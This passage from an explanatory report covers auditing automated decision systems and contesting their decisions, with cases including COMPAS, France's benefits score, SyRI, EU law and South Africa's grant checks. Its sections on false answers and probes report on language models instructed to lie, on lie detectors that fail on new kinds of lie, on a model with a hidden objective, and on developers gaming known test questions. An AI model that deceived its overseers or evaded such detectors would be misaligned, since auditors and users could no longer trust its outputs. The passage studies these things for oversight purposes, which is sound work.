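These ratios had a legal effect. Under equal-treatment law, a considerably higher rate for one group is enough to presume indirect discrimination, and so is a smaller gap that persists over time, such as the one in the third row. The tax authority then has to prove in each parent's case that it did not break the law. According to the Institute's full report, College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen*, neither the reason for a gap nor anyone's intention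 matters at this stage. Zaccour and colleagues cite the investigation as an audit that used only confusion matrices. They describe it as comparing men and women, but the Institute's reports compare people by origin.

A ratio doesn't show the size of the two rates. The risk model's ratio of 8.39 could mean that it selected about 8 people in 1,000 from one group and 1 in 1,000 from the other, or about 42 in 100 and 5 in 100. Whoever draws up the totals also chooses the groups. The Institute counted anyone with a foreign nationality or a recent immigration date (in practice, after 1 January 1989) as foreign, because officials might recognise such people as foreign, for instance by their names. An evaluator who wanted to compare mothers with fathers would have to ask for new totals. Totals alone also don't show why the rates differ, and the authority and the parents will argue about that next.

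### Individual records

Suppose the invented city adds country of birth to its files and finds that the score flags 8 per cent of foreign-born claimants and 4.25 per cent of the rest. With one row per claim, the expert can also sort the claimants by their working hours:

| | Foreign-born claims | Flagged | Other claims | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular hours | 2,000 | 280 (14%) | 3,000 | 420 (14%) |
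| Regular hours | 2,000 | 40 (2%) | 13,000 | 260 (2%) |
| All | 4,000 | 320 (8%) | 16,000 | 680 (4.25%) |

The gap disappears among people with similar hours. Foreign-born claimants get more flags because more of them work irregular hours and so report more changes of income. A neutral rule that disadvantages one group more can still be indirect discrimination, but the expert now knows which rule the city has to justify.

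The best-known audit of this kind concerns COMPAS, the tool that rated Eric Loomis. According to Zaccour and colleagues, in 2016 the newsroom ProPublica used a public records request to get individual defendants' records, including the tool's ratings. It compared the ratings with what the defendants later did and concluded that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, the developer replied that COMPAS was calibrated across groups, so a given rating meant the same chance of reoffending in every group.

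Both sides can be right about the same records, as an invented example with 1,000 defendants in each group shows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high-risk | 500 | 250 |
| Of these, reoffended | 300 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Rated low-risk | 500 | 750 |
| Of these, reoffended | 100 (20%) | 150 (20%) |
| Did not reoffend | 600 | 700 |
| Of these, rated high-risk | 200 (33%) | 100 (14%) |

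In either group, a person with a high rating has a 60 per cent chance of reoffending, as the developer would point out. But a person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a high rating in group A as in the other group. Vadlamani and colleagues mention that a software tool for checking fairness claims confirmed both sides' claims about COMPAS.

Better access may prevent such disputes when they are about missing data, but even full access would not have settled the central disagreement about COMPAS, which was about which of two error rates matters more. Zaccour and colleagues make a broader claim. They think such disputes arise largely because auditors have too little access, and that better access could prevent them.

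ProPublica's records showed which rating a defendant got, but an evaluator would need to run the model to find out which rating he would have got with one fewer conviction.

### How many cases are enough

A rate calculated from a sample has a margin of error, and the gap between two rates has a larger one. For random samples of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people with rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual 95 per cent margin is

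$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

To measure the gap to within 3 percentage points either way, an evaluator needs about 2,134 cases from each group if both rates are near 50 per cent. If one group makes up only 5 per cent of the caseload, the evaluator has to draw about 42,700 cases at random to get 2,134 from that group.

That number is higher than necessary. It includes some 40,600 people from the larger group, which makes the estimate of their rate so precise that the margin of error on the gap between the groups shrinks to about 2.2 points. A margin of 3 points requires only 22,500 random cases. If the operator lets the evaluator choose how many records to take from each group, 4,268 in total are enough for the same margin. An evaluator should therefore negotiate for the right to sample by group before asking for more records.

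A margin of 3 points may also be too wide to be useful. The gap in the city is 3.75 points, so an estimate that could be off by 3 would leave the size of the gap largely unknown. Narrowing the margin to 1 point would take about 4,400 claims from each group, and the city has only 4,000 foreign-born claimants. It makes more sense to request all 20,000 rows, from which an evaluator can count that year's flag rates exactly.

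### Noisy, incomplete and artificial data

Organisations often thin out or blur data before giving it to auditors. Zaccour and colleagues measured how badly this can mislead an auditor. They trained models as the audited organisation would, audited them with damaged data, and compared each result with that of an audit using complete data.

Zaccour and colleagues used two datasets. One covers 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia, and the model predicts who will reoffend within three years. The other covers 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State, and the model predicts who has public health insurance. They checked both for a gap between two racial groups. The models treated the groups fairly equally, so they also made strongly biased versions by reassigning most of the people with positive predictions to the disadvantaged group. They held back 30 per cent of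 the people for the audit and repeated everything over 100 random divisions of the data.

The simulated auditor had one of three levels of access: confusion matrices only, individual records with the model's predictions, or individual records without them. In the last case, the auditor knew the model's type and settings and trained a copy on part of the records. Zaccour and colleagues then damaged the data in five ways.

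**Noise in the totals.** Differential privacy protects people by adding a random number to each count before an organisation publishes it. The size of the noise depends on a setting called the privacy budget, ε, and in this experiment it averaged 1/ε people per count. With ε = 0.5, the city's 320 flagged foreign-born claimants might appear as 318 or 323. The flag rate still comes out at 8 per cent, but a neighbour can't use the table to work out whether the cleaner is one of them. With more than 5,000 people, even noise of about 20 per count (ε = 0.05) was unlikely to mislead the auditor about whether there was a gap and whom it hurt. With 1,000 people, ε had to be about 0.5 or more.

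This is a modest standard of success. With 5,000 people from the insurance data and ε = 0.5, fewer than half of the estimates fell within the range that the complete data gave. Reducing the noise further barely helped, so the small sample was probably the main cause.

**Small samples.** When the true gap in the parole data was −0.07, a disadvantage of 7 percentage points for Black people, over 10 per cent of samples of 1,000 would have led an auditor to report a slight bias against white people instead. With samples of 500, the figure was 25 per cent. For simple random samples, the formula above gives roughly 1 and 5 per cent. The simulation also resampled each sample and redrew the division between training and audit data, which probably accounts for some of the difference. For a strongly biased model, samples of every size tested were very unlikely to show bias against the wrong group,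 though their estimates of the gap could still be far from the true value.

**Missing fields.** An organisation may leave fields out of the records to protect privacy. This does not affect the estimate of a gap if the records already contain the model's predictions. But if the auditor has to run the model on the records, losing a single important field can mislead him. In the strongly biased versions, missing fields made the bias look smaller. Unimportant fields mattered less, but the insurance audit became unreliable after losing only two or three.

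**Values missing from one group.** Zaccour and colleagues deleted some values of the five most important fields, but only for the disadvantaged group. With 1 per cent of the values deleted, 72 per cent of the estimates still fell within the range from the complete data when the auditor had the model's predictions, but only 25 per cent did when the auditor had to train a copy of the model. Missing values could make fair models look biased or biased models look fairer.

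**Synthetic data.** An organisation can also train a program on its real records to generate artificial ones with similar statistics. This method gave the worst results. One generator, PrivBayes, produced data in which the groups looked equal however biased the model was. Three others understated the difference between groups. A city that gave its auditor synthetic claims would appear cooperative, but the auditor would tend to miss bias in the system.

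With audit samples of the same size, training a copy of the model worked about as well as having the original's predictions. But training used up 70 per cent of the auditor's records, so he needed many more of them. In the parole case, he needed about 160 per cent more records than the experiment had provided to reach a high standard of reliability. He also needed correct information about the model, which an uncooperative firm is unlikely to supply.

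These simulations simplified the auditor's task. The auditor always knew each person's race and true outcome, the model's output was a yes or no, and the data had only one kind of flaw at a time. An auditor who gets 800 incomplete records with no record of ethnicity is in a worse position than any of the simulated auditors.

### Running the model on invented people

With black-box access, the expert can enter the cleaner's claim twice, altering only the number of income changes. If the score falls from 83 to 61, the city can't attribute the difference to her rent or her job. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* gives this as a main argument for making black-box access the minimum for any audit. Such evidence definitely comes from the system under test, while a pattern in training data or code may never affect a decision. The expert can also run the test before the city starts using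 the score, and repeat it unchanged when the firm replaces the model.

The same paper proposes treating an audit like a trial. The auditor presumes that the system meets the standard, and drops this presumption only if the results would be very unlikely for a compliant system. He decides beforehand how much risk of a false accusation is acceptable. That decision determines how many queries he needs and whether queries alone are enough to reach a conclusion.

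An experiment with invented claims has its own limits. Changing one field of a claim may produce a household that couldn't exist, such as a one-person household with three school-age children. Casper and colleagues point out that the results depend on which inputs the evaluator thinks to try. They add that an evaluator with black-box access can't see the parts of a system. Suppose that everyone without a credit history gets a very high score. The expert can establish that this happens, but he can't tell whether the broker's data, the integrator's software or the model is responsible.

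The French agency that pays family benefits scores recipients to decide whom to check. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, campaigned with other groups for the source code and later published it, along with the variables and their weights. The method is simple. According to a parliamentary question in the Assemblée nationale, each variable gets a coefficient between −0.81 and +0.89, and the program adds these up and converts the sum into a risk between 0 and 1. If the conversion is the usual logistic curve, a coefficient of 0.89 would raise a risk from 0.20 to 0.38.

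Anyone with the model's weights could explain why the score targeted a file. La Quadrature du Net's *CAF* reports that a former director had defended the score as the opposite of discrimination because nobody could explain this. La Quadrature du Net constructed typical profiles of recipients and calculated their scores. Journalists separately analysed many of the same materials for Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France’s Mass Profiling Machine* and found that the model systematically gave higher scores to single parents, people who struggled to pay bills and people on disability benefits.

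Zaccour and colleagues say La Quadrature du Net had less access than this for its audit. By their account, the group knew the model's form but had no labelled records and couldn't query the agency's own system. The group's own publication, however, includes the weights. With or without the weights, an evaluator can use invented profiles to learn how the formula treats a single mother, but not how many single mothers it flagged or whether agency staff find more errors in their files than in others. The agency would need to show that staff do find more errors in those files to defend the weights.

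The code was also out of date. In late 2022, France's commission on access to administrative documents supported the release of previous versions only. La Quadrature du Net published its analysis of an older version in November 2023, and it reports that the agency did not publish the current code until 15 January 2026. For more than two years, outsiders could describe in detail how an old score had worked but could only suspect that the new one was similar.

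### Looking at the model's internal numbers

Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need more than queries. Their strongest reason is that access to a model's weights makes failures easier to find. An evaluator who can only query the model has to guess which inputs will make it fail. One who has the weights can calculate the gradient, which is how the output would change with each part of the input, and follow it towards a failure. They say that many search methods that use only queries are inefficient ways to estimate the same gradients.

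This matters more for larger inputs. The firm's network has 40 fields, so the expert can estimate all its slopes around one claim with 41 queries, one for the claim itself and one for each changed field. A small photograph with 150,000 colour values would take about 150,000 queries, while someone with the weights needs only a single pass through the network. Much of the research that Casper and colleagues cite concerns images and language models, so their argument is more convincing for the language model that reads the caseworkers' notes than for the score.

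Internal access can also provide evidence that a system doesn't use certain information. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' politics. If nobody can tell from the model's internal numbers whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model probably doesn't adjust its answers to users' politics. The expert could try to predict each claimant's country of birth from the network's 100 intermediate values. If he fails, the score probably doesn't depend on country of birth, though a better method might succeed. If he succeeds, the network holds the information but may not use it.

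Casper and colleagues also expect white-box access to produce better explanations of individual decisions, but the evidence for this is weaker. Integrated Gradients, a white-box method, did little better than guessing in most of the experiments that Bilodeau and colleagues ran.

### False answers

Everything so far assumes that the organisation under audit tells the truth. It can mislead an auditor at any level of access, by handing over an unrepresentative set of records or by answering the auditor's queries from a different model. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Others have shown that people can manipulate explanation methods to give innocent reasons for harmful decisions. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected an emissions test and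 ran more cleanly during it. An organisation can also mislead an auditor by accident, for example when a contractor connects the auditor's test page to last year's version of the model.

The expert can guard against deception by combining levels of access. If he enters the cleaner's 40 fields as they stood on the day she was scored, the system should return her score of 83. If it returns a different score, he isn't testing the model that scored her. To deceive him, the firm would also have to alter the city's decision records and the integrator's logs, and guess which of the 20,000 claims he will pick.

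### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues tested how far an auditor can make up for limited access with more data or more computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do three audit tasks. They varied what information each probe received, how many queries it was trained on, and how many adjustable numbers it contained. They ran every combination 64 times.

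For the first task, they trained 1,650 small yes-or-no models on artificial data, each with a different gap between two groups, and the probe had to estimate the gap from 4 to 100 queries. A bigger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was fairly large. Access to the models' internal values reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This small benefit makes sense because a gap between groups is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough outputs needs nothing else. The benefit of a bigger probe may come partly from the set-up, since an auditor could subtract one average from the other without training anything.

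The second task was to detect false answers. The simulated developer sometimes replied to a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen because it was similar but got the opposite prediction. Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen false answer than to a randomly chosen honest one. If a detector gives three false answers scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two honest ones 0.5 and 0.2, it ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

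With only the models' predictions, the probe scored about 0.5, no better than chance, regardless of its size or the number of queries. A bare "yes" could come from many different inputs. Averaged over the different amounts of data and computing power, access to the model's raw numerical score added 0.08, the internal layer nearest the output another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05. These gains bring the total to about 0.69, so even with every layer, the average probe ranked nearly a third of the pairs wrongly.

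For the third task, the probe had to recognise lies by four openly available language models with between 24 and 72 billion weights. The lies came from a collection in which the models were instructed to deceive the user about simple facts. With access to one internal layer, the probe needed only 100 conversations to reach 0.92 on average, slightly better than the 0.90 it reached with 3,000 conversations and no internal values. With one layer and 3,000 conversations it reached 0.98, and further layers added almost nothing. Scores varied widely between models. From the text alone, the probe reached 0.91 for Google's Gemma and 0.78 for a model from the French company Mistral.

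Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on kinds of lie that were absent from their training data, such as a model denying that it knew something when a user had stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, in which the model chose a different answer under pressure, the probes did no better than guessing. More training data often made the results worse. The probes had perhaps learned to recognise traces of the instruction to lie, which may be absent when a lie arises in another way. With Meta's Llama, the results fell least for the one new kind of lie in which the instructions could also tell the model to lie. An auditor who had tested a detector only on the kinds of lie used in its training would have been far too confident in it.

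These results partly support Casper and colleagues. An evaluator with query access and enough data can measure a gap between groups very well, even if a city refuses to hand over the model's weights. Predictions alone were useless for catching false answers in the experiment, though an auditor in practice might catch some by checking the answers against old decisions, which the probe could not do. Internal access greatly improved detection of the kind of lie the probe was trained on, but sometimes made detection of other kinds worse.

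Neither work can settle how much access an audit of a benefit score needs. Casper and colleagues argue from a survey of other people's research and do not compare audits of decision systems at different levels of access. Goyal and colleagues built classifiers with five inputs and artificial data, so these lacked the mislabelled cases and forgotten fields of a real system. They also used real language models, but the lies came from a benchmark. A better-designed probe could do more with the same access, so their figures are a lower limit on what auditors can achieve. Their experiments also gave the probes access to the internal layers at most, and did not test what an auditor could learn from the training data, the documents or questioning people.

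### Documents and staff

Some facts about a system can't be found in its model. The city set its threshold at 80 because it had staff for 1,000 investigations. The expert could learn that from a memo but not by querying the score. Casper and colleagues argue that access to such information, called "outside-the-box" access, helps auditors design better tests and trace faults to their source. If the city's papers show that half of the training files came from one neighbourhood's anti-fraud drive, for example, the expert knows which postcodes to test first.

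Audits of training data can find problems even after thousands of people have used the data. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used public datasets that found hateful and child-abuse content earlier users had overlooked. Goyal and colleagues describe an exercise in which researchers gave a language model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only send queries failed. The exercise doesn't show how much the weights and the data each contributed, but it is direct evidence that queries can miss what fuller access reveals.

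Internal documents may also show what an organisation already knew. In the French case, La Quadrature du Net says it obtained a 2025 study in which the benefits agency recognised the score's discriminatory effects. The group and its allies have been challenging the score in France's highest administrative court since October 2024, so this is one party's description. SAF's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), a statement by the coalition behind the case, adds that France's official rights defender also confirmed the discrimination in observations to the court. If the description is accurate, the agency had better evidence about its score than outsiders could get from the code, because it could compare results for the real people it had scored.

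Staff can explain things that nobody wrote down. A caseworker can tell the expert that "missed appointment" sometimes means the office cancelled. A programmer may remember why the firm dropped a field. But people forget, and some have a job or a reputation to protect, so the expert should look for records that confirm what they say. Documents that the firm wrote to win the contract have the same weakness.

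Even with all of this, the expert can't find out how much fraud the score misses if the city has never investigated unflagged claims, and he can only ask the city to start investigating them.

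## What affected people can learn and contest

The cleaner has none of the expert's access, only a decision letter that doesn't mention the fraud score. She has to learn that the city used a score before she can challenge its role in the decision. She then needs the reasons for her score, a chance to check the data behind it, a way to contest the decision and, if she wins, a remedy that somebody carries out.

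*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites reports that American states have failed people at several of these steps, by not telling them about a decision, explaining it inadequately, or giving too little information about how to appeal. People can sue over such failures, but many lack the money or time, or don't know their rights. Suppose the invented city is in the EU, where those rights are unusually detailed.

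### Learning that a system was used

A Dutch system called SyRI ("system risk indication") linked records from tax, benefits, housing and other agencies to find people who might be committing fraud. If it flagged someone, the ministry issued a risk report, which could lead an agency to investigate. The law required the government to announce each SyRI project in the official gazette, but it did not require anyone to tell the people whose data the project used, or even those named in the risk reports.

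Civil liberties groups and a trade union federation challenged the legislation behind SyRI, the Dutch government's fraud detection system. In February 2020, the district court of The Hague accepted that the government may use new technology against fraud, but held that the legislation violated the right to private life because it was not transparent or verifiable enough. People could not defend themselves against a report they didn't know about, and those the system had not flagged couldn't check whether the government had handled their data properly.

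The state had refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people would adapt their behaviour to it. As a result, the judges couldn't determine whether SyRI did large-scale data mining, as the groups said, or simply compared existing records, as the state said.

The cleaner can get past this step without suspecting anything, as long as she knows she can ask for her data. Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets anyone ask an organisation whether it is processing their data, and get a copy. The city normally has a month to reply. A score of 83 attached to her claim is data about her, so the copy should include it, unless a national law validly restricts access to protect fraud investigations.

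The EU's AI Act will put more of the burden on operators by requiring them to tell people when a high-risk AI system makes or assists a decision about them. High-risk uses include decisions about public benefits. This duty was due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties for such uses to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Some governments also publish registers of their systems, but the cleaner can't learn from a register whether the city scored her claim.

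### Getting reasons

Eric Loomis knew that COMPAS had rated him high-risk because the rating was in the report the judge read before sentencing. He argued that he could not challenge the rating's accuracy while the developer kept the scoring method secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument. It reasoned that the rating came from his own answers and his public criminal record, both of which he could check, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence.

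The court limited how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain a score must carry warnings, including that the developer won't disclose how the tool weighs its factors and that some studies suggest it may rate minority defendants as riskier more often than it should. A judge can't learn from these warnings whether the score is wrong about the defendant in court. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers.

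Demanding reasons independent of the score would do little for the cleaner. Her letter already includes such a reason: the two payments, which on paper justify the decision without the score. But no caseworker would have looked at her bank statements if she had scored 79.

Canada has published much more about one of its systems, a model that the immigration department uses to sort applications for visitor visas from abroad. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's documents about the model with what applicants write online. The model sorts applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible, but only officers can refuse an application. A published peer review describes the model as a decision tree, a series of simple tests that a person can follow. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the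 tree because it was easier to explain.

Applicants benefit little from the published assessment, which gives few details of the features the model uses or how the sorting affects an application. It mentions bias tests and logs, many of which the department has not made public. Only nine of its 65 questions about risk ask for a written explanation.

Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. One poster's friend had applied for a transit visa for a layover of about four hours, with C$1,500 to spend in Canada. An officer refused the visa, partly because the friend's assets were insufficient for the trip, and the poster asked, "Is this not enough?" Other users recommend showing proof of property or a letter from an employer, and they compare refusals to work out what the department wants. People with unusual circumstances probably get the least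 from these comparisons.

Only about 160 of the posts (5 per cent) concerned this kind of visa, and people who post on Reddit are not a representative sample. The study also can't show that the model contributed to any refusal. Officers couldn't tell an applicant whether it did, because the department doesn't show them the model's analysis. This protects applicants from officers who might defer to the model, but it also means that the officer who signs a refusal can't explain how the system sorted the application. Secrecy doesn't prevent gaming either. Das and colleagues warn that applicants who guess at the criteria may tailor or misrepresent their circumstances, which gives officers more to check and delays everyone else.

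### What European law requires of an explanation

The cleaner's main rights under EU law overlap, but each has different conditions:

| Provision | When it applies | What she can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15, general right of access | Whenever an organisation processes her data | A copy of the data and any available information about its source |
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | At least when Article 22 covers the decision | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences |
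| GDPR Article 22(3) | Solely automated decisions that rest on a contract or her consent | Human intervention, a chance to give her view, and a right to contest |
| AI Act Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk AI system | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 22 generally prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The city will say Article 22 doesn't apply, because a caseworker read the bank statements and made the decision.

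The EU's Court of Justice weakened that defence in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The invented city relies only on the score when choosing whom to investigate, because it investigates every claim that scores 80 or more. It is less clear whether an investigation affects people significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. The Hague court thought that a SyRI risk report significantly affected private life, but did not decide whether the article applied. The cleaner therefore has a good argument that she is entitled to an explanation of her score, but a court might not accept it.

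If the cleaner has a right to an explanation, the Court of Justice's ruling of 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, sets out what that explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must show her which of her data the agency used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The city therefore couldn't satisfy the cleaner's request by sending her the 4,201 weights, or refuse it because the network is complicated.

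The court suggested that telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. For example, the cleaner could learn that she would have scored 61 with one income change instead of three. An evaluator can check such a statement by running the model again. The statement also avoids dividing the score into shares, which depend on a baseline that the claimant never sees.

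But the city and the firm still choose which changes to mention. In the earlier example with three fields, either a lower rent or fewer income changes would have brought the claimant under the threshold, so the city could truthfully mention just one. If it mentions only the rent, she will think she narrowly missed the cut-off because her flat is expensive, and won't realise that the income changes from her working hours also made her a suspect. A letter could include both, but with 40 fields a complete list would not be concise.

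*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* also deals with trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied access to information if disclosing it would endanger a trade secret, but the Court of Justice held that national law can't decide the outcome in advance. An organisation that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. In the cleaner's case, an authority might inspect the weights and allow her only a description of how the score used her data. This is better than what Loomis got, because somebody independent can test the claim of secrecy.

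Article 86 of the AI Act would suit the cleaner better in one respect, because it covers decisions that a human makes based on a system's output. She could ask the city directly for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the score's role. However, the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover systems that only apply rules written by people. A spreadsheet like the Dutch fraud scorecard might therefore fall outside Article 86, although it can harm a claimant as much as a neural network can.

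She may also have to wait. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and it is outside the chapter containing the high-risk duties that the Omnibus postponed. But it covers only high-risk systems, so an operator could argue that it has no practical effect until the rules for those systems apply. A claimant would be safer relying on 2 December 2027. As originally passed, the Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make some systems already in use comply.

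In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) object to relying on explanations like these. Writing about a draft of the AI Act, they distinguish disclosure, which lets outsiders see the original material, from communication, in which an organisation describes material it keeps hidden. With communication, the organisation controls the account and nobody outside can check it. They concede that many people find raw documents hard to use, but argue that journalists, lawyers and campaigners can read the documents on their behalf.

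Their objection applies to any letter the city writes about its own score. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* partly answers it, since an authority may now see the material behind a disputed explanation. But this safeguard works only if someone complains, and a claimant who gets a fluent and plausible letter may see no reason to.

### Checking the data

An explanation can be accurate even when the data behind the decision is wrong. If the data broker has mixed up the cleaner with her indebted namesake, the city can truthfully write that her financial stress rating raised her score. Article 15 entitles her to any available information about where the rating came from, and Article 16 entitles her to have wrong data corrected. She can use these rights only if the officials can find the data. Busuioc and colleagues recount that Dutch parents who tried to challenge the childcare benefit system were told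 that officials could not access the algorithm's inputs.

Bad data affected South Africa's national Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays R370 (about US$23) a month to adults who have little or no income. The social security agency, SASSA, automatically compared each application with government databases and with the applicant's bank account. In January 2025, High Court judge Leonard Twala found both checks unconstitutional in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*.

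Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable. People still appeared in outdated tax, student aid or unemployment insurance records, and the agency refused them without checking why their names were there. The government argued that applicants should update their own entries. Twala called this absurd, since the databases belong to the government.

The bank check could go wrong even when the data was correct. It counted all the money paid into an account that month and excluded anyone who had received more than R624. Suppose an applicant earned R300 and a neighbour sent her R400 to buy medicine for him. She would fail the check because R700 had been paid into her account. Twala held that "income" means money received regularly from work or investments, and that "financial support" doesn't include occasional help. By those definitions, the cleaner's loans from her sister would not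 count towards the limit. The cleaner could check her bank statements and find no mistake, because the dispute is about what the payments were for.

Nobody has measured how many South Africans these checks wrongly excluded. The campaigners who brought the case cited a 2021 report that suggested a false rejection rate of 35 per cent, or about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. This is a rough estimate, inferred from the age of the unemployment data and how often people change jobs. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when new rules took effect. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley attributes the decline in successful applicants to the digital process. But the new rules also cut the income limit from R595 to R350, which must have excluded many people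 whatever technology the agency used.

Sometimes a person can't verify a score even if she knows all of her own data. The Houston school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that estimates a teacher's effect on her students' test results. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS kept its method secret from both the teachers and the district. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the teachers' expert had seen far more of the code than any teacher could, but still failed to reproduce the scores.

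Each teacher's score also depended on data about other teachers. In a much simplified version, a teacher's score is her students' average gain minus the average gain across all teachers. If three teachers' classes gain 6, 8 and 10 points, the average is 8, and the teacher whose class gained 6 scores −2. If the 10 was entered by mistake and the true gain was 4, correcting it lowers the average to 6 and raises her score to zero. She couldn't have found the error in her own records, which were correct. She would have needed the records of a colleague's students, which privacy law would normally keep from her.

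The district admitted that mistakes happened but said it could not correct one teacher's score without paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores. The judge concluded that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right.

### Contesting the decision

South African applicants who knew exactly what was wrong still couldn't do much about it. The grant's rules allowed an appeal but barred evidence that the applicant had not provided with the original application, and the online form had no place to upload additional documents. An applicant refused because of an old database entry therefore couldn't submit proof that the entry was out of date. The government conceded in court that the appeal was too narrow. Twala deleted the word "not" from the rule that applicants "may not" submit new evidence, which allowed them to submit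 it.

*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that, at a later hearing, the campaigners said 99 per cent of appeals failed and called this a "massive red flag". The percentage alone can't show how many refusals were wrong. If an appeal only repeats the check on the same data, it will nearly always produce the same answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. For the same reason, the government can't use the failed appeals as evidence that its decisions were correct.

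The cleaner can at least bring new evidence to her tribunal, such as a statement from her sister. The tribunal might consider her score of 83 irrelevant, since it doesn't affect whether she had undeclared income. But the caseworker had seen the score before he decided not to believe her. If it affected his judgement, it was evidence against her that she never had a chance to answer. She could have answered that only 200 of the 1,000 flagged claims turned out to involve fraud, so a flagged claimant is probably honest, even though she is much more likely than average to have committed fraud.

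Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people a right to contest automated decisions, but only those based on a contract or consent, as Lyons and colleagues explain. A city that runs its benefits system under a statute would rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law. That statute must contain suitable safeguards, but the GDPR doesn't spell them out as it does for decisions based on a contract or consent. The cleaner's right of appeal therefore comes mainly from national law.

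Where Article 22(3) does apply, guidance suggests that the organisation that made the decision must review it, but does not specify how. A second official who looks at the same file and score might satisfy the rule's wording without giving the person a real second opinion. Lyons and colleagues also cite a survey of 519 social media users, which found that some platforms had no process for reviewing content moderation decisions and that others often gave no instructions for starting a review.

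Lyons and colleagues discuss researchers who distinguish recourse, which is knowing how to get a different result, from appeal, which is being able to show that the decision was wrong. The statement that one income change would have brought the score down to 61 offers a kind of recourse. A loan applicant might use similar advice to pay off a debt and apply again, but the cleaner can't lawfully use it because she has to report changes in her income. To appeal, she would need to know whether the city's facts were right and whether it may treat irregular hours as grounds for suspicion at all.

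### Getting a remedy

The Houston judge said that when an agency makes important decisions with a secret algorithm that people can't check, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the secret intact. He let the teachers' due process claim go to trial, and the parties settled later in 2017. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on algorithmic scores they could not verify. No teacher learned how SAS's program had calculated her score.

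The South African court ordered much wider changes. Twala struck down the online-only rule and the automated checks, and told the government to produce a plan to raise the grant and its income limit. He also ordered a plan to deal with late payments, because each month 10 to 15 per cent of successful applicants did not receive their money. He gave the government four months to deliver the plans, although it had asked for about two years.

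Applicants are still waiting for those changes. In March 2025, Twala gave the government permission to appeal his orders (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). Because of the appeal, the orders have not led to immediate changes, according to Sowetan's *Why government is challenging ruling on ‘exclusionary’ SRD grant* (2026). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. It had still not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). A person whom the system wrongly excluded for the 22 months between the High Court's decision and that date would have missed R8,140, at R370 a month.

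The government's main argument on appeal is cost. allAfrica's *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* reports its lawyer as saying that the changes could cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year, depending on how much the grant and the income limit rose. He also defended the bank and database checks as necessary to prevent fraud, while acknowledging that no system is perfect. Cost may well be a serious objection to raising the grant for millions of people, but it is a weaker objection to letting an applicant prove that a database entry is out of date, because she already meets the conditions the government set.

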